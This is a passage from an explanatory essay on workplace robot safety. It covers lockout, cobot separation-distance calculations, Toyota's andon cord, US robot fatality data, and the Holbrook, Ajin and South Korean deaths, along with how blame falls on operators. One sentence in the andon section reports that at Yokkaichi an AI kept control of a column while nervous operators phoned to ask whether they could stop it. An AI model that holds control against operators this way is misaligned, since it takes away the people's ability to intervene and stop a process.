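Stopping a machine does not by itself protect someone who goes in to repair it, because a colleague who cannot see her might restart the line. With lockout, she cuts off the machine's energy and secures the switch or gate with her own padlock. Everyone else who enters adds their own lock and removes it on leaving, so the machine cannot start until the last person is out.

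Cutting the electricity may not be enough, since a raised press can fall under its own weight. In 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld two citations against a company called Argent. An employee had reached past the gate of a press to straighten material without locking the press out, and the company's written procedure for that press did not properly address the danger of it falling.

### How far away is safe?

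Many cobots work without a fence, so the control system has to keep the robot away from people by slowing or stopping it. The rule for this comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates the specification. The specification's distance formula is now in an annex that a cell builder must follow to claim conformity with the standard.

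The formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap between person and robot before the robot is still. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives its terms:

*S* = *v*_h × (*T*_r + *T*_s) + *v*_r × *T*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

Here *v*_h and *v*_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other. *T*_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, *T*_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *S*_s is how far it travels while braking. *C* is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. *Z*_d and *Z*_r allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

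Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second, the usual assumed walking speed, while the robot moves towards her at 1 metre a second. Detection takes 0.1 seconds. The robot then takes another 0.3 seconds to stop and travels 0.2 metres as it does. The three allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
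| Robot's movement before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | | 0.20 m |
| Smallest safe distance | | 1.14 m |

If the cell has no sensor and a colleague watching it presses the emergency stop one second later than the sensor would have, the person approaching walks another 1.6 metres in that time and the robot moves another metre. The safe distance grows by 2.6 metres, to 3.74 metres. Around a single point, the area of floor that must be kept clear grows from 4 square metres to 44.

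One second is also an optimistic estimate, because the colleague has to be looking the right way, recognise the danger and reach the button. She will probably be slower after an hour of watching nothing happen. A moving robot therefore has to stop itself when someone is close to it. The button is still useful for dangers the sensors cannot detect, such as smoke, and for stopping the robot once it has trapped someone.

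The result depends on conditions that change with use. In a similar calculation, *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) shows the required distance growing by almost a metre, to about 2.86 metres, when a robot becomes slower to react and its braking and sensing get worse. Weaker braking accounts for 70 centimetres of the increase. A plant that measures stopping distance only when it installs the robot could later run it too close to people without knowing.

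The calculation is harder for humanoids. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride, and that nobody has certified that time. The robot may also be walking towards the person. A fixed arm can usually brake and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop that leaves the system in a safe state, so engineers first have to work out what a safe state is for a humanoid.

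### The cost of stopping too often

A robot can slow down gradually before it stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when she reaches the protective field. If the protective field ended at 1.14 metres and the warning field at 2.14 metres, the robot would run at half speed when she was 1.64 metres away.

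The standard speed rule can still reduce production a lot. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving parts near a person for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). The robot completed 41 rounds under the standard rule, compared with 994 under a controller that used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between them and let the robot swerve.

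That robot often strayed far from its planned path, which could confuse people or make it hit other equipment. A second version strayed 63 per cent less on average. The standard rule held the robot to 15 per cent of its intended speed on average, so the simulated person must have been close to it much of the time, and most plants would see a smaller slowdown.

Such production losses matter for safety because they give a plant a reason to shrink the scanner's protective field or switch the scanner off. Moving a walkway or a parts trolley may restore most of the lost production while keeping the scanner on and its field unchanged.

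People who share a bench with a cobot work within 1.14 metres of it all day, so distance cannot protect them. ISO 10218 also allows power and force limiting, where the robot may touch someone, but too gently to injure them. This works for a padded arm carrying a plastic cover, but less well for one carrying sharp-edged steel. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US safety regulator OSHA, calls for guards that can detect individual limbs and for more attention to preventing finger amputations.

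### Toyota's line-stop cord

Human intervention works better for problems that develop over seconds or minutes, such as a missing bolt, a warped part or an odd noise. The best-known example is the cord that Toyota hung along its assembly lines, which any worker may pull when they notice a problem. Some plants now use buttons instead. Toyota calls the principle *jidoka* and traces it to a loom that its founder's father designed to stop when a thread broke.

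When a worker pulls the cord, a lamp lights up on an overhead board, called an *andon*, to show which workstation needs help, and the team leader comes over. The line normally keeps moving until the end of the current work cycle, which lasts about a minute. If the worker and leader solve the problem in that time, the leader cancels the signal and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, that section of the line stops at a fixed point, where everyone has just finished a task. The team looks for the cause afterwards.

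This default gives the worker real authority to stop the line without asking permission, because the line stops unless somebody cancels her signal. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the AI kept control of the column while nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it.

The system works only if workers are not penalized for pulling the cord, because they usually have to act before they are sure. Suppose one in five suspected faults is real, each check takes half a minute, and a missed fault takes an hour to repair once the seats are in. Checking five suspected faults then takes two and a half minutes and saves an hour of repair. But if a supervisor complains about the four false alarms, the worker learns to wait until she is certain, and by then the car has moved down the line.

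The BBC reported in 2007 that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the line-stop cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. A large car plant is very unlikely to have so few problems, so the Ford figure is good evidence that installing a cord does not give people the confidence to use it.

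There is less evidence that the cord itself improves quality. NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota ran with General Motors from 1984, employed many workers whom GM had laid off from the same factory, and they soon built some of GM's best cars. But besides introducing the cord, Toyota had changed the training, the teams and the way managers treated people.

Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, two American labour writers, argued in 1988 that managers could also use the lamps to drive workers harder. If no lamp comes on for a while, managers can conclude that the line has slack and speed it up or remove a worker until the lamps start flashing again. Parker and Slaughter called this "management by stress". The worker can still stop the line, but she has no say over its normal speed, and each improvement she helps make could leave her with more work.

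The habit of speaking up may not spread beyond the assembly line either. In December 2023 an outside committee reported that Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, had been cheating in safety tests for decades. The engineers who ran those tests had no equivalent of the cord, and the committee blamed the cheating on tight development schedules and a workplace where staff found it hard to raise problems with managers.

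Even where the cord works well, it cannot protect someone from a robot, because the line may keep moving for most of a minute after a pull and a robot can cross its cell in a second.

### Forty-one deaths

The best American figures on people killed by robots at work come from Layne (2023), *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. The national register of workplace deaths had no category for robots, so Layne searched its descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and read the matches. He found 41 deaths in 26 years and thinks he probably missed some.

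In 32 of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the person, and 34 involved a stationary robot. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The register described the work for 17 of those 24, and 12 of the 17 had been clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These small interruptions can happen several times a shift, which makes it tempting to skip a lockout that takes longer than the repair.

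Deaths stayed roughly level over the period while the number of robots grew. This may mean each robot became less dangerous, but Layne did not calculate a rate. Most of the deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, so they are weak evidence of the risk from cobots or humanoids.

Newer national figures are hard to find. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, updated its overview page, *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), in October 2026, and the page still cites Layne's study. Injuries are much more common than deaths. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

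### Wanda Holbrook, Michigan, 2015

Wanda Holbrook was an experienced maintenance technician at Ventra Ionia, a factory that made trailer-hitch assemblies for Ford pickup trucks. She died on 7 July 2015. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), from the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan, contains the account on which both sides agreed.

The line had six zones with movable walls between them. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button at its door and waited for a green light. The robots in that zone stopped and its walls rose to keep out the robots next door, which kept working. She then had to put a lock on the open door.

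That day the robot in zone 150 had reached over the lowered wall into zone 140 for a part and got stuck. Holbrook entered zone 150, which shut that zone down. She had to get into zone 140 to free the robot, and she climbed over the wall instead of walking round to zone 140's door. Zone 140 therefore stayed switched on, and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.

When she moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered an empty fixture, although a part was still in it. A shift of four millimetres was enough to cause this error. A robot from zone 130 then reached in to place a new part and crushed her head.

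Several safeguards failed together. Holbrook had not locked out zone 140, the wall was low enough to climb, the sensors gave a false reading, and opening one door stopped only one zone. No one else seems to have been close enough to help. The control panel she had with her operated the robot in zone 150, not the one that hit her.

The people who could have prevented her death were those who chose the line's design and programming. Within hours of the accident, somebody reprogrammed the line so that opening any door in that section stopped all three zones involved. A programmer could have made the same change at any time after installation, although each stop would then have lost more production. Under the tracing condition of meaningful human control, the failure leads back to these people even though none of them was there.

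Prodomax, which had designed and built the line, argued that it was not liable because Holbrook had misused the line. The judge rejected this defence. In Michigan a manufacturer can be liable for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen, and Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to stop people climbing between zones. From a platform in zone 150, the lowered wall was only 94 centimetres high. The judge allowed the product-liability claims to continue but did not decide whether the design was defective.

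Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the part for robot manufacturers, adds reasonably foreseeable misuse to the risk assessment.

### A robot cell in Alabama, 2016

The second American case shows that even a bystander with full authority can do little. *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC* is a decision by a judge of OSHRC, the US commission that reviews workplace-safety penalties. It describes the death of a 20-year-old machine operator at Ajin USA, which supplied parts to Hyundai and Kia. The operator had worked there for about three months.

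On 18 June 2016 a sensor fault stopped a machine inside a robot cell. Several employees, including two supervisors, went in to find the problem, and nobody put a lock on the gate. The operator followed them. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine while she was standing about 45 centimetres from her supervisor, and she died the next day.

The supervisor was as close as anyone could be and had the authority to stop the robot, but he could not have reacted in time. He could, however, have intervened earlier. Security video from the previous 15 minutes showed operators entering cells without locks five other times, and each time a supervisor was present and did nothing.

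Senior managers had known about the problem for much longer. In October 2014 one of them warned colleagues by e-mail that employees were skipping lockout and that some managers condoned it. The plant's safety manager sent similar warnings in November 2015 and six weeks before the accident. In 2020 the company agreed to plead guilty to wilfully breaking a safety rule and causing the operator's death. The civil penalties in the judge's decision, including those the company had stopped contesting, total about $1.3 million.

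The cell's design also made the shortcut tempting. Welding dust regularly covered the sensors. Workers could reach some of them from the front, where a light curtain protected the workers, but not the one the operator was trying to clear. Moving the hard-to-reach sensors, or fitting an air jet to keep them clean, would remove many of the reasons to enter the cell.

### A vegetable plant in South Korea, 2023

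The evidence on the third death comes from press reports, so it is less certain. In November 2023 a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong County seized a man and pressed him against a conveyor belt. CBS News (2023) reported that his employer, a company that installs industrial robots, had sent him to check whether the machine was working properly.

The worker killed by a robot in South Korea was preparing a test that had already been postponed because of trouble with the robot's sensor, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*. Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that he was checking the sensor when the gripper closed on him.

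If these accounts are right, the missing safeguard was a way to test the sensor without letting the arm move at full force. Testing often needs some power, so lockout is not always possible. Robots usually have a slow manual mode for this, in which the arm moves only while a person holds a switch halfway down. The arm stops if the person lets go of the switch or squeezes it hard in fright. The reports do not establish whether this robot had such a mode or whether anyone was close enough to press a stop button.

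| Death | Main barriers that failed | Who could have intervened, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2015 | Lockout, and a gate that stopped only one zone | The line's designers and managers, before the accident |
| Alabama, 2016 | Lockout, which supervisors did not enforce | Supervisors at the gate; managers during the previous 20 months |
| South Korea, 2023 | Probably a safe mode for testing | Uncertain; whoever planned the test |

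### Who takes the blame

A worker who skips a lockout is easy to blame, especially if she dies. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

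Her main industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, especially if they knew something was wrong but lacked the information or power to fix it. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer instead. By the time the story became public, months of investigation had already found a software error.

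The South Korean case fits this best. In *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kim reported for the Associated Press that within two days police said early evidence pointed to human error rather than a machine fault, though they were still investigating whether the robot was defective or badly designed. "Human error" could also include a mistake by whoever planned the test, but most readers would probably think of the man who died.

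Holbrook's case fits only in part. Prodomax tried to put the responsibility on her by alleging misuse. The press, however, took her husband's side, with headlines such as IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory*. These were also misleading, because the robot did what it was programmed to do when the sensors registered an empty fixture. Blaming a rogue robot draws attention away from the designers and managers just as effectively as blaming the technician does.

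The employer received a $7,000 fine, according to Food Manufacturing's *widower sues equipment manufacturers*. The dead worker's husband sued the companies behind the equipment, and by September 2021 Prodomax was the only remaining defendant.

At Ajin the blame went to the company, contrary to Elish's general expectation. Investigators had the video and three e-mails, which made it hard to present the operator's missing padlock as her lapse. Without that evidence, the company might have argued that she had ignored a clear written procedure. US law gives employers a defense if they show that an employee's misconduct was unforeseeable or that they could not have prevented it.

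These few cases cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Detailed court records exist mainly where somebody had the money or the legal duty to challenge the first explanation, so cases in which nobody challenged it are probably missing. Elish is also concerned with people who had little control, which only partly describes Holbrook. She could have used the door, but she had no control over how far the shutdown extended, how sensitive the sensors were or how often parts jammed.

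Investigators can separate these questions by listing everyone who could have prevented the accident, what each knew and how long they had to act. At Ajin, the managers had 20 months after the first e-mail, the supervisors had about a quarter of an hour in front of the cells, and the man next to the operator had perhaps a second.
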